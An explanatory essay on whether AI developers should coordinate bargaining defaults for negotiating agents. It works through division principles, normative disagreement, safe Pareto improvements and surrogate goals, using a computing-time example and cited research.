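# Should AI developers agree on shared bargaining defaults for their systems?

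## How agents with different ideas of a fair split fail to agree

An AI agent is a program that takes actions on someone's behalf, and people now use agents to negotiate. *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery* (2026) lists supply contracts, radio spectrum, legal disputes and diplomacy among the areas where agents increasingly act as go-betweens. Behind each agent are the company that trains the model (the developer), the business that puts the agent to work (the deployer), and the person or organisation the agent bargains for (the principal). Two agents negotiating with each other may come from different developers, and quite possibly nobody has checked whether they agree on what a fair deal is.

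A bargaining norm is any rule an agent follows about which deals to propose, accept or refuse, and how to treat a counterpart that follows another rule. A default is how an agent behaves unless its deployer or principal instructs otherwise. Whether developers should agree on some of these defaults is a fairly new question, but it rests on an old finding in economics that several rules for dividing a gain have good arguments behind them but produce different splits.

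### The bargaining problem

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, set out the model that economists still use. Two parties can gain by working together in more than one way, and neither can affect the other without consent. The analyst lists every possible deal and what it is worth to each party, along with the disagreement point, which is what each side gets if there is no deal. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, points out that a deal needs the consent of both sides, while either side alone can bring about the disagreement point by refusing. Each party can therefore block any deal it considers unfair.

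A deal is Pareto optimal if no other deal would make one party better off without hurting the other. Theorists mostly assume that sensible bargainers will reach one, but there are usually a great many to choose from.

Suppose two agents, A and B, have 100 hours of computing time to share. Each hour is worth 1 unit to A and 0.5 to B, and B can use at most 70 hours. Without a deal, both get 0. If the agents use all 100 hours, any split that gives B between 0 and 70 is Pareto optimal, because moving an hour from one agent to the other helps one and hurts the other. Any hours B gets beyond 70 are wasted. Requiring Pareto optimality therefore rules out only wasteful splits, and the agents can still disagree about which of the others to choose.

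### Four principles and their answers

A division principle is a rule for choosing one split of the gains from a deal. Four are common in the literature. In the formulas below, a and b are what A and B get from a deal, and a₀ and b₀ are what they get without one (the disagreement point). aₘₐₓ and bₘₐₓ are the most each could get from any deal that leaves the other no worse off than without a deal.

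| Principle | Formula | A's hours (and gain) | B's hours | B's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | maximise a + b | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | the Pareto-optimal deal where (a − a₀)/(aₘₐₓ − a₀) = (b − b₀)/(bₘₐₓ − b₀) | 58.8 | 41.2 | 20.6 |
| Nash | maximise (a − a₀) × (b − b₀) | 50 | 50 | 25 |
| Egalitarian | maximise the smaller of (a − a₀) and (b − b₀) | 33.3 | 66.7 | 33.3 |

The utilitarian principle maximizes total utility. Each hour that goes to B instead of A lowers the total by half a unit, so A gets every hour. The disagreement point does not appear in the formula, and Kıbrıs notes that the rule can therefore leave a party with less than it would have by walking away. In this case, B gets exactly what it would get with no deal.

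Under Nash's principle, the fair split is the one that maximizes the product of the two agents' gains. If B receives h hours, that product is (100 − h) × 0.5h, which is largest at h = 50.

In *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) started from different axioms and arrived at a different unique solution. It gives each party the same fraction of the best outcome that party could hope for. A's best outcome is 100 hours, worth 100 units, and B's is 70 hours, worth 35. If B receives h hours, then (100 − h)/100 = 0.5h/35, so h = 41.2 and each side gets 58.8 per cent of its best outcome. B's limit of 70 hours doesn't affect the Nash split, but it reduces B's share under this solution by nearly nine hours.

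The egalitarian principle equalises the gains themselves. If B gets h hours, the gains are equal when 100 − h = 0.5h, so B gets 66.7 hours. B gets twice as many hours as A because it gains half as much from each hour.

Three of the four answers also depend on what happens without a deal. If A could get 20 units elsewhere, B's hours under the Nash principle would fall from 50 to 40.

### How the claims collide

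Suppose that A follows the Kalai-Smorodinsky principle and claims 58.8 hours, while B follows the egalitarian principle and claims 66.7. The claims total 125.5 hours, but only 100 are available, so there is no deal if neither agent lowers its claim. A's proposal would have given B 20.6 units, and B's would have given A 33.3. Each agent therefore turned down an offer much better than what it ended up with, by following a rule that a reasonable person could defend. This is a deadlock, a negotiation that ends without a deal although some deal would have left both sides better off.

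*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) gave this conflict its name. In the paper's scenario, principals train their systems separately, each to maximise a welfare function, a formula that scores outcomes for the two parties together. If the welfare functions are inconsistent, the agents are in normative disagreement and may fail to coordinate even though both are trying to cooperate.

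A and B can hold different principles from the table in twelve ways. In six of them, the claims add up to more than 100 hours, which threatens deadlock. In the other six, each agent holds a principle that is generous to its counterpart, and hours are left over. Deadlock would therefore threaten only half of these cases if principles were assigned at random, but they may not be. The economist Nalebuff (2019) observed that when two perspectives on fairness lead to different outcomes, each side picks the one that favours it, and described a real case, a negotiation over $5 million of possible savings with a partner 2,000 times the size of Nalebuff's own side. Agents whose principals choose norms in this way would usually claim more than 100 hours between them.

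Requiring principles to be impartial rules out only some self-serving claims. A principle is impartial if swapping the names of the parties doesn't change the score it gives an outcome, and Stastny and colleagues use this requirement as a filter. Suppose B demands all 70 hours it can use, which gives A 30 units and B 35. A split with 65 hours for B gives A 35 and B 32.5. An impartial principle must prefer the second split, because its higher figure is the same and its lower figure is better. The same reasoning rules out any split that gives B more than 66.7 hours, but impartiality rules out nothing else, so it settles only the last 3.3 of the 70 hours in dispute.

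The principles conflict because the parties are differently placed. If B valued an hour as much as A does and could use any number of them, the Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky and egalitarian principles would all give each party 50 hours, and a utilitarian would not object. Payments can also remove the conflict. Nash showed that when the parties can pay each other, and money measures their gains, his solution gives both the same profit. In the example, A would take all 100 hours and pay B 50 units, and the other principles would agree. A would end up with 50 units instead of the 58.8 it claims under Kalai-Smorodinsky, so it might prefer a split without payments. This suggests that normative disagreement should trouble agents less in simple sales than in disputes over things that nobody can easily price. It can still arise in commerce, as Nalebuff's $5 million case shows. Nalebuff was particularly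 worried that people who accept the same axioms still reach different answers when they frame the problem differently. For example, if A and B are both egalitarians, but A equalises hours and B equalises gains, A will claim 50 hours of computing time and B will claim 66.7.

### Why greater intelligence does not settle it

Better AI models may well have the same disagreements. Nash's bargaining model already assumes two bargainers who are highly rational, equal in skill and fully informed about each other's preferences, yet Nash still needed further axioms to reach a single answer. Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced one of those axioms and reached a different answer. More reasoning power helps an agent work out what its principle implies, but it is much less clear that it helps the agent choose the principle.

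A clever agent might still refuse 41.2 hours when the alternative is none. Torges explains in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* that an agent may have a standing commitment to refuse offers below its standard of fairness, because the commitment makes it harder to exploit. If B accepts anything better than nothing, A can offer it a single hour. Torges expects that developers would not put up with systems this pliable, and that bargaining can fail once agents are even somewhat less pliable. Stastny and colleagues point out that milder flexibility also has a drawback, since an agent that will settle under either of two principles ends up with whichever one a more stubborn counterpart insists on. In the example, B would get 25.5 fewer hours as a result, and a principal who expects this has a reason to ask for a stubborn agent.

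A better objection is that some results in game theory seem to imply convergence. Kıbrıs describes a game, due to Van Damme, in which each side declares a division principle. If the principles conflict, the game removes every deal that gives a side more than it asked for, applies both principles to the remaining deals, and so on. For a large class of principles, the only equilibrium (a pair of choices from which neither side gains by deviating alone) is for both to declare Nash's. Bargainers who take turns making offers also end up near the Nash split if they are patient enough. So if advanced agents all ended up in games like these, they might converge on the Nash principle without anyone having agreed on it.

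But other games lead to other principles, and Kıbrıs cites one that produces the Kalai-Smorodinsky split. Compared with Nash, A does 8.8 hours better under Kalai-Smorodinsky, and B does 16.7 hours better under the egalitarian principle. Both therefore care which game they play, so they would have to bargain over the game, which amounts to bargaining over the same 100 hours. Torges describes this as "incompatibility problems all the way down". Torges allows that sufficiently reasonable agents might look for axioms they can both accept. This seems plausible, but nothing guarantees that training will favour agents that do it. Training may also have fixed their preferences between principles long before they meet.

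*Solipsistic superintelligence is unlikely to be cooperative* (2026), from Google DeepMind, extends the doubt to systems far more capable than people. It argues that a system trained as if the world were a fixed source of feedback will face a different world once it is in use, because its presence changes how others behave. On this view, parties cooperate by selecting one equilibrium among several, and an agent does not learn to do this by getting better at solving tasks on its own.

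These are arguments against a guarantee of agreement, and they don't establish how often capable agents would deadlock. The language models in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) accepted most offers, so they did not behave like agents that insist on their own idea of a fair split. A and B could also avoid deadlock by agreeing in advance to toss a coin between their two proposals. A could then expect 46.1 hours and B 53.9, and both would be far better off than with nothing.

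### Bluffing, private information and plain error

Most of the reasons negotiations fail have nothing to do with principles. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) summarises the standard list, which the political scientist James Fearon drew up to explain why rational states go to war. The parties may be unable to commit credibly to a settlement, may hold private information and have reasons to misrepresent it, or may be fighting over something they cannot divide. None of these problems is present in the computing-time example, where both agents know all the numbers, the hours are divisible, and each trusts the other to keep a bargain.

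Small changes to the example show the other causes of disagreement. Suppose both agents follow the Kalai-Smorodinsky principle, but B bluffs that it can use all 100 hours. If A believes this, B's share rises from 41.2 hours to 50. On another occasion, A may refuse an honest claim because it suspects a bluff. Now suppose B is honest but doesn't say how many hours it can use, and A wrongly guesses 40. A then claims 71.4 hours and B claims 41.2. These claims total 112.6 hours, more than the 100 available, so the agents deadlock even though they have the same idea of fairness. An arithmetic error could have the same effect.

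Commitments can also conflict when neither has anything to do with fairness. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* describes one agent that locks in a demand for 50 per cent of a resource while the other locks in a demand for 70 per cent. They reach no deal, so each does whatever it had planned to do without one. Both may simply have been trying to commit first.

These failures look much alike to a deployer who reads the log afterwards, because each shows two offers and two refusals. One way to tell them apart is to imagine that both agents disclose all their facts, correct their arithmetic and withdraw any threats. If knowing B's true limit of 70 hours is then enough to bring the claims together, the problem was information. If A still claims 58.8 and B still claims 66.7, they disagree about principle, and better disclosure won't help them agree.

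The line between a conflict of norms and a factual mistake isn't always clear. Torges describes agents that start with different assumptions about, for example, how likely it is that a counterpart's threat is real. Many starting assumptions are reasonable and no rule of rationality singles one out, so a clash between them resembles a conflict of norms more than a mistake. Clifton notes that a single take-it-or-leave-it proposal breaks down if the agents use different bargaining solutions, or if they differ slightly in their estimates of what each side stands to gain. A shared principle for dividing the gains would fix only the first problem.

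### Where a default can sit

A developer can put a norm for its agents in more than one place, but it does not control all of those places.

| Layer | Who controls it | What it might contain in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The developer | Rewards for proposing 50 hours each |
| Published behaviour document | The developer | "Do not punish a counterpart for following another impartial principle" |
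| Deployer's instructions | The deployer | "Never settle for less than 55 hours" |
| Principal's instructions | The principal | "I need 40 hours by Friday and am flexible about the rest" |
| Communication protocol | A standards body or the operator of a marketplace | "If claims exceed 100 hours, draw lots between the two proposals" |

Training gives an agent a norm whether or not anyone chose it. *Conditional Graph Diffusion for Negotiation Support* (2026) cites work by Bhattacharya and colleagues in which fairness in language models' bargaining emerged from pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, without any explicit guarantee. It also cites Lewis and colleagues, who found that further training for reward alone destroyed agents' even-handedness in a bargaining game. Developers have only limited control over these norms. Torges thinks that they probably could not write a decision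 rule directly into a model, since the model may represent such rules only implicitly, and that they would instead have to agree on rewards, training environments or the manuals for people who rate the model's answers. Two runs of the same procedure can still produce incompatible rules, because training starts from random numbers.

A behaviour document states in ordinary language how a developer's model should act. Outsiders can read it more easily than a training run, so it is the natural place for a promise to other companies. DiGiovanni mentions the possibility of writing strong norms of impartiality for bargaining into such a document, which others can audit. The wording might be general ("treat both parties' interests alike") or as specific as a formula. The general wording would not help A and B agree, since both of their principles are already impartial.

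Instructions from deployers and principals by definition displace a default. *Conditional Graph Diffusion for Negotiation Support* reviews work by Mouri Zadeh Khaki and Choi, who found that fairness violations went together with aggressive prompts to maximise reward. A few lines from a deployer may therefore undo what a developer put in. Third-party enforcement partly reduced the problem.

The protocol is the set of rules and message formats through which agents exchange offers. Unlike the other layers, it applies to both sides of a negotiation at once. A behaviour document covers one developer's agents wherever they go, while a marketplace can require every agent that enters to accept the same tie-break. *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery* presents a method for finding the Nash split, and a marketplace could offer both parties a tool of this kind to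 calculate it. Torges raises the related possibility that a third party builds a bargaining module so good that all developers adopt it for its performance, which would make their agents compatible without any developer having planned it.

### Three positions

One position is that developers should agree on a single division principle, such as the Nash or the egalitarian one, so that agents from different companies work out the same split. Torges suggests that developers might coordinate on features such as a welfare function for systems to maximise jointly.

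Another approach would let each agent keep its own fairness principle and have developers agree only on a fallback procedure for incompatible demands. This is close to the safe Pareto improvements that DiGiovanni describes in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*. These are changes to how agents bargain that leave every party at least as well off, whatever their original strategies were.

The remaining position is that developers should make no agreement at all, and should leave bargaining norms to customers, competition and trial and error.

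## The case for a common division principle

The fullest case for a shared principle comes from Torges (March 2021) and from a research agenda Clifton published a year earlier. Both were writing about AI systems far more powerful than any then in use, whose failed negotiations might end in war. Torges uses the Cuban Missile Crisis to explain why good intentions aren't enough. Both governments would have regarded nuclear war as a moral catastrophe, but they nearly started one because they bargained badly. Two agents can likewise serve their principals faithfully and still end up in deadlock.

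The argument for a common division principle is that companies building systems separately may give them incompatible rules. Nobody can count on the systems to agree on a common rule later, because they would have to bargain over which one to use. Developers can agree on one now because they don't yet know whom each rule will favour.

### How separately built systems come to differ

A system usually earns less reward in training when it fails to reach a deal, so it learns to reach deals with the counterparts it trains with. Torges points out that this doesn't guarantee it will reach deals with another company's system, and compares the systems to people who grow up in different cultures. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and the other accepts or leaves both with nothing. Torges cites Henrich and colleagues, who found that average offers ranged from 25 to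 57 per cent across fifteen small-scale societies, compared with 42 to 48 per cent among Western university students. Most studies also find that people cooperate less with players from another culture, but Torges treats this as weak evidence because people may simply distrust strangers.

Experiments with machines give more direct support. Stastny and colleagues trained agents in separate runs and then had them play each other (cross-play). In games with several defensible outcomes, cooperation fell a little when the agents had learned to maximise the same welfare function, and a lot when they had learned different ones. A shared principle therefore prevented much of this loss. The agents were simple learners in small games and fully knew each other's rewards, so the size of the effect may not carry over to language models.

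Waiting for cleverer agents to settle the matter is also risky. Clifton describes commitment races, in which each side tries to lock in its demands before the other does, like a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the window. By the time agents are clever enough to look for a compromise, they or their overseers may already have made commitments that rule one out.

### Why ignorance makes agreement easier

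Developers who meet to choose a rule are bargaining too, so it isn't obvious why they would do better than their agents. Torges argues that they would because they know less than their agents do.

Suppose that developers X and Y must each build one of two division principles, Rule 1 or Rule 2, into their agents. A game used by Stastny and colleagues has payoffs that fit this case. If both developers choose Rule 1, X gets 3 and Y gets 2. If both choose Rule 2, X gets 2 and Y gets 3. If they choose different rules, their agents deadlock and both get 0. Both developers want to match, but X prefers to match on Rule 1 and Y on Rule 2.

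Suppose X isn't sure which rule will favour it. If p is the chance that Rule 1 is the one that gives X 3, then Rule 1 is worth 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p to X, and Rule 2 is worth 3 − p.

| Chance that Rule 1 favours X | Worth of Rule 1 to X | Worth of Rule 2 to X | X should choose Rule 2 if the chance that Y will is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 | 2 | 60% |
| 75% | 2.75 | 2.25 | 55% |
| 60% | 2.6 | 2.4 | 52% |
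| 50% | 2.5 | 2.5 | 50% |

At 50 per cent, both rules are worth 2.5, so it only matters that X and Y choose the same one. If they chose at random without talking, they would match only half the time. But if they can talk, one can name a rule and the other has no reason to object. Torges concludes that developers in this position are sure to coordinate, provided they know about the problem, can communicate and don't find coordination too burdensome.

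The developers don't have to be completely ignorant of which rule favours them. If X is 60 per cent sure, it would gain only 0.2 by getting the rule it prefers, and would lose at least 2.4 from a mismatch. X also gains nothing on average by waiting to find out more. If both developers learn which rule favours them and then choose separately, in one equilibrium each picks its own favourite 60 per cent of the time. They then match 48 per cent of the time and expect only 1.2 each. Ignorance helps but isn't necessary, because developers who know everything could still toss a coin between the rules, which is worth 2.5 to each.

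Torges also expects human psychology to help. People tend to fear losses more than they value gains, and they respond weakly to the size of the stakes, so they should care more about avoiding a disaster than about winning an advantage. They may also not know the full range of possible deals. Torges quotes Young (1989), who argued that negotiators in this position look for deals that benefit everyone, while those who know the full range turn to bargaining tactics. Negotiators who don't know the range may, however, settle on a deal that is worse for everyone than one they never found.

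The problem is harder when the rules produce different totals. In the computing-time example, suppose each developer thinks its customers are equally likely to be in A's position or B's. The utilitarian principle gives A 100 units and B nothing, an average of 50. The average is 39.7 under Kalai-Smorodinsky, 37.5 under Nash and 33.3 under the egalitarian principle. Developers who cared only about averages would all choose the utilitarian principle. But the one that later turned out to serve B would get nothing from the agreement and could abandon it without losing anything. The fear of losses that Torges describes might prevent this by steering developers towards a principle that gives both positions something.

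### Whether the agreement would enforce itself

In *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment*, Clifton (2020) describes an equilibrium among the developers' agents as a "self-enforcing contract". Each developer wants to keep to its part as long as it believes the others will keep to theirs. If X and Y have both adopted Rule 1, Y gets 2. If Y switches alone, its agents deadlock with X's and it gets 0. Y would still lose by switching after discovering that Rule 1 favours X, so the agreement can outlast the ignorance that made it possible. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side gains by breaking its promise while the other keeps it. Torges therefore expects an agreement on compatible features to be very easy to enforce.

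That reasoning applies once developers have agreed, and whether they agree depends partly on when each one chooses. In Torges's model, coordination is certain only when one developer moves first and the other can see its choice. In a close race, both may have committed to a rule before seeing the other's, and the rules may not match. A developer with a clear lead can set the rule for everyone, but Torges notes that a developer so far ahead might come to dominate anyway.

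Developers also release new versions of their systems, which gives a developer disadvantaged by the current rule a reason to hold out for a better one. Suppose Y switches to Rule 2 and X gives in after one release. Y loses 2 in that release and gains 1 in every later one, so Y comes out ahead if at least three more releases follow. If X refuses to give in, both get nothing until the dispute ends. Torges also concedes that people within a company can disagree and that its preferences can change. A company may sign the agreement and then balk at the cost of implementing it, or new leaders may value the agreement less than their predecessors did.

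The self-enforcement claim has two further gaps. First, it depends on mismatched agents reaching deadlock. If X's agents would rather give way than lose a deal, Y may profit by making its own agents more demanding. Second, the claim covers only the choice of rule. An agent can apply the agreed rule and still lie about the facts that go into it, as B did in the earlier example when it claimed to have a use for all 100 hours.

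### What developers could adopt

The most ambitious option is an agreed welfare function. In Clifton's sketch, the developers first simulate how different pairs of agents would perform together, then bargain over the welfare function. The disagreement point is something like the highest payoff each agent could guarantee itself whatever the other did. Each developer then deploys the agent that maximises the agreed function, along with a test for cheating and a punishment for it. The test might flag any single departure from the agreed behaviour, or only cases where an agent's average reward falls below what cooperation should bring.

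The punishment could do a lot of harm. In the most extreme version, an agent that detects cheating does everything it can to hurt its counterpart from then on. Clifton considers this extremely dangerous and suggests more forgiving punishments. In one of Stastny and colleagues' games, agents also sometimes mistook a counterpart's different idea of fairness for cheating and punished it. Such an agreement could therefore worsen relations between members' agents and those of a developer that stayed out.

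Developers could also coordinate on how they train their systems. Torges suggests shared training environments, or tournaments in which systems from different companies meet before release. Developers could also be required to test each new system against those already in use, so that later developers adapt to the first. Torges warns that this might encourage companies to race to be first. Developers might also give the same instructions to the people who rate their models' answers, or adopt common written guidelines for high-stakes negotiations.

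As with behaviour documents, general wording about fairness would not help A and B. The wording "Reward proposals that equalise the gains" would point them both towards giving B 66.7 hours, but developers will find it harder to agree on texts this specific.

Agents that follow the same division formula can still disagree about the facts. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026) models a buyer's agent and a seller's agent that both want to divide the gains equally but estimate the product's value to the buyer differently. Suppose the product costs the seller 40. The buyer's agent puts its value to the buyer at 80 and offers 60, while the seller's agent puts it at 120 and asks for 80. They may fail to trade even though they agree on what is fair. In Xie's model, verification can recover the trade only if it covers the point in dispute. Proof that the seller's agent followed the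 agreed rule would not help here, because the agents disagree about the product's value to the buyer.

### Agreeing on the facts first

*Collaborative game specification* (Clifton, 2021) proposes a procedure for such cases. Each agent has a private model of the options and what each side would get from them. The agents report their models to each other, and each decides whether the other's report is close enough to its own to be believable. If so, they combine the reports into a common model, for example by averaging them, and apply an agreed solution to it. If not, they do whatever they would have done without the procedure.

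In the earlier case, A and B both follow the Kalai-Smorodinsky principle but deadlock because A thinks B can use only 40 hours, not 70. With the procedure, they average the two figures to get a limit of 55 hours. B then gets 35.5 hours and A gets 64.5. B does worse than it would if A knew the truth, but much better than with no deal.

Averaging rewards exaggeration. If B reported that it could use 100 hours, the average would be 70 and B would get 41.2 hours. The agents therefore need a cutoff. If A refuses to combine reports that differ by more than 40 hours, B can report at most 80, which gets it 37.5 hours, only two more than an honest report would. But A will also refuse when an honest report is more than 40 hours from its own, so Clifton expects agents that use this simple version to sometimes fail to agree on a model.

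Clifton tried the procedure on a game of chicken in which each agent sees the payoffs with some random error. When the agents use their usual strategies, both drive straight on a quarter of the time. The procedure lets each agent distort its report in its own favour, within limits, and combines the reports only if they are close enough. Clifton chose the cutoff by trial and error, and suggests that real training would search for a good one. Real negotiations are far more complicated than a two-by-two game, so a person demonstrating the procedure for an AI system to imitate might struggle to write down a model. Clifton suggests extracting one from an existing system instead.

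Clifton acknowledges that the procedure could make matters worse. The agents might agree on a model in which conflict is the expected outcome, and practice with explicit goals and calculations might encourage them to pursue goals more single-mindedly elsewhere. Even with the procedure, the agents would still need a shared principle. If A applied Kalai-Smorodinsky to the common model and B applied the egalitarian principle, they would deadlock as before.

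### One joint system instead

The other way to avoid incompatible rules is to build only one system. Torges considers options ranging from a joint engineering project to a full merger. If every developer took part, there would be no separate systems to bargain with each other, and the developers would have less reason to race. Each developer would also find it much harder to back out. Torges thinks this would probably be better for the world, especially in a close race, although it might speed up AI development and would raise difficult questions about how one system should weigh the goals of several owners.

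Torges nevertheless sees weak reasons to expect developers to prefer separate, compatible systems. A joint system needs a joint organisation, which quickly becomes harder to set up as the number of companies grows, while each additional company that adopts a common standard creates very little extra work for the others. Torges knew of no case in which organisations had merged to solve a coordination problem of this kind; the partners in projects such as CERN and the International Space Station mainly wanted to share costs and expertise. Developers of a joint system would still have to bargain over shares in the company or over the system's goals, possibly under scrutiny from competition authorities.

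In ordinary commerce, a joint system would solve less of the problem, because a buyer and a seller want different prices even if the same model represents both. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude models traded the belongings of 69 employees, and every agent used the same model in the run whose deals the company honoured. The agents still had to haggle, and they made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. Participants rated the deals close to the middle of a scale whose ends meant unfair to one party or the other. This is encouraging for agents with a common origin, but Anthropic did not compare them with agents from other companies.

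### What developers know in 2026

Developers can now measure quite a lot about whom a bargaining rule would favour, though when Torges wrote in 2021 it was easy to believe they couldn't tell. According to Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026), researchers at Yale have run thousands of negotiations among five leading models to see which does best and why. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) set flagship models from three companies against each other in a supply-chain game. Google's Gemini-3-Pro took 66.7 per cent of the gains as a buyer and 47.9 per cent as a seller, while Alibaba's Qwen3-Max took 27.3 per cent as a seller.

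These figures suggest that if all agents had to split the gains evenly, Gemini's buyers would lose nearly 17 percentage points and Qwen's sellers would gain almost 23. For Google, the alternative to a shared rule would then be profitable deals, rather than the zero in Torges's argument. A developer in that position might well prefer no rule. The figures measure how well the models bargain, though, so they don't measure whether a company's customers would do better under the Nash principle or the Kalai-Smorodinsky principle.

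But such an advantage may not last. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 took 37.9 per cent of the gains as a buyer against a copy of itself, but 54.7 per cent against the other companies' models. Because a model's results depend on its counterpart, a model that does well now could do badly against a rival's next release. Developers choosing a rule for many years ahead therefore still know fairly little about how their later models will do under it, even if they know exactly how their current ones perform.

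Large developers also have customers on both sides of many deals. Suppose Rule 1 gives buyers 3 and sellers 2, Rule 2 does the reverse, and half of a developer's customers are buyers. Both rules are then worth 2.5 per customer, so the developer can be indifferent between them even if it knows whom each rule favours. If 60 per cent are buyers, Rule 1 is worth only 0.2 more per customer. Having customers on both sides seems a more durable basis for agreement than ignorance, because better measurement doesn't weaken it.

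This argument doesn't cover every company. Choudary (2026), in *Agents*, describes Muse and Instinct, two new agents that represent consumers, and PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) describes agents that already negotiate supplier contracts for corporate buyers. A company that makes only agents like these knows which side its agents will represent. A developer that serves mostly large corporations also has reason to prefer a rule that divides gains in proportion to size, which would have hurt Nalebuff in his negotiation with a much larger partner. Some of these specialists may be deployers that build on another company's model. The model's developer could then remain neutral, but the deployer could override any default the developer had agreed to.

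Torges also expected developers to be unsure of their own values, including which idea of fairness they prefer. At least one still seems to be. Loupia (2026), in *Les agents IA négocient à votre place*, reports that Anthropic is consulting law firms on how they defend a client without crushing the other side, before it sends its own agents into such negotiations. If each developer settles this question alone, the companies could enter negotiations with firm and conflicting preferences, even if none knows which rule would benefit its customers most.

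## The case for agreeing only on what happens after a disagreement

Developers that cannot agree on what is fair could still agree on what their agents do when their claims conflict. One agent could keep following the Kalai-Smorodinsky principle and the other the egalitarian one. They would bargain as before, and a fallback procedure would apply only when they were about to end without a deal.

In the computing-time example, A claims 58.8 of the 100 hours and B claims 66.7. One possible fallback, the leftover rule, gives each agent the hours the other did not claim. Another is to toss a coin to choose between the two proposals.

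| Outcome | A's hours | B's hours | Unused hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadlock | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Leftover rule | 33.3 | 41.2 | 25.5 |
| Coin toss, on average | 46.1 | 53.9 | 0 |

The leftover rule wastes a quarter of the computing time, but both agents do far better than in a deadlock, and neither has to accept the other's idea of fairness. The coin toss wastes nothing and gives each agent 12.7 more hours on average, so it seems clearly better as long as the agents don't adjust their claims to the fallback.

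### Safe Pareto improvements

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) developed a formal theory of this approach in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*. In their main example, two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want a desert containing oil. Each parliament appoints a commission to decide whether to demand the desert or yield it. Both commissions will raise armies, because a country with an army can invade one without. If both also demand the desert, there will be a war.

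The parliaments don't know what their commissions will decide, but they can still instruct the commissions to raise no army and to treat conflicting demands as if they were as bad as war.

| The countries' choices | Payoffs with armies | Payoffs in the new instructions | Real payoffs without armies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand the desert | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only Aliceland demands it | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
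| Only Bobbesia demands it | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither demands it | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The commissions face the same numbers as before, so they should make the same choices. The only difference is that a clash of demands now gives each country 1 instead of −3. The improvement is safe because neither parliament has to estimate the chance of war or give up any chance of winning the desert. Each parliament must make its instruction conditional on the other giving the same one, because otherwise either country could profit by raising an army after all.

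The argument assumes that representatives never choose an option that is worse for them than another whatever the other side does, and that they play two games the same way if the games differ only in their labels and the scale of the payoffs. The second assumption might not hold for language models, which might be more cautious about a war than about a harmless quarrel with the same payoff numbers.

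Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, explain why it matters that nobody has to predict how the bargaining would have gone. If A and B were asked to toss a coin instead of negotiating, A might be certain that B would give way and expect 58.8 hours from holding out, while B might be just as certain of getting 66.7. Both would then refuse the toss. A would refuse if it thought B more than 78 per cent likely to give way, and B would refuse if it thought A more than 81 per cent likely to do so. Each might also exaggerate its confidence to get better terms. A coin toss that applies only after both have held out avoids this problem, because it replaces only the deadlock and neither agent has to give up its chance of winning the negotiation.

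Sauerberg and Oesterheld also measured how often safe improvements exist in random two-player games, using 50,000 games at each of seven sizes. Instructions like those the two parliaments gave produced an improvement in 6.4 per cent of the games. The figure rose to 46.3 per cent with payments and "token games", in which the players choose between meaningless labels after agreeing what actions and payments each pair of labels will trigger. However, 71 per cent of this larger set of improvements helped only one player. Random payoffs are also a poor model of negotiation, because a deadlock in negotiation by definition leaves a better deal untaken, which random payoffs don't guarantee.

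### Surrogate goals and simulated conflict

Some agents bargain by making threats, and a fallback can make those threats less harmful. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann imagines that Alice wants money but cares more about staying alive, so Bob could demand money by threatening to kill her. Alice therefore adopts a new goal of preventing anyone from making a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. If she cares about this even more than about her life, Bob can threaten to make the sphere instead. If the bargaining fails, Bob makes the sphere and Alice survives. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld first proposed such surrogate goals in unpublished work in 2016.

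Alice may still lose her money. Baumann thinks a surrogate goal should make threats neither more nor less attractive to the person making them. If it made them more attractive, Alice would face more extortion. If it made them less attractive, Bob might punish her for adopting it, and he would target her life. DiGiovanni describes a way to get the same effect without changing an agent's goals. The agent gives in to a harmless threat as readily as it would to an equally credible real one that takes slightly more resources to carry out. Whoever is making the threat then needs slightly fewer resources if they choose the harmless version.

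Bob has to believe that Alice really cares about the sphere, but once she does care, she has a reason to hide it. Baumann suggests that Alice announce the change before making it, or that developers build surrogate goals into AI systems from the start. In *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, Baumann adds that the parties may not know how attractive the other side finds each kind of threat, which makes it hard to choose a surrogate goal that leaves the incentives unchanged.

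Another option is simulated conflict, in which agents bargain as they normally would but honour the result of a simulated fight if they fail to agree. Suppose A and B would both flood the computer with jobs if talks failed. The scramble would jam the machine for 40 hours and leave A with 35 hours and B with 25. If both trust a simulation of the scramble, they can skip the real one and divide all 100 hours in the same proportion, so that A gets 58.3 and B gets 41.7.

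DiGiovanni considers it a strength that such methods preserve each side's bargaining power, because no side weakens its position by agreeing to them. But they also preserve any unfair advantage. If A did well in the scramble only because its principal owns more machines, A does equally well in the simulation.

### What self-interested agents would accept

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) asked whether agents would adopt a fallback out of self-interest in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*. In their model, each party hands its decision to a program that can read the other party's program before acting. For example, two AI assistants are arranging a meeting. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first principal and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth 1 to the first and 3 to the second, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, there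 is no meeting and both principals get 0. Each assistant may insist on its principal's favourite slot because it expects the other to give way.

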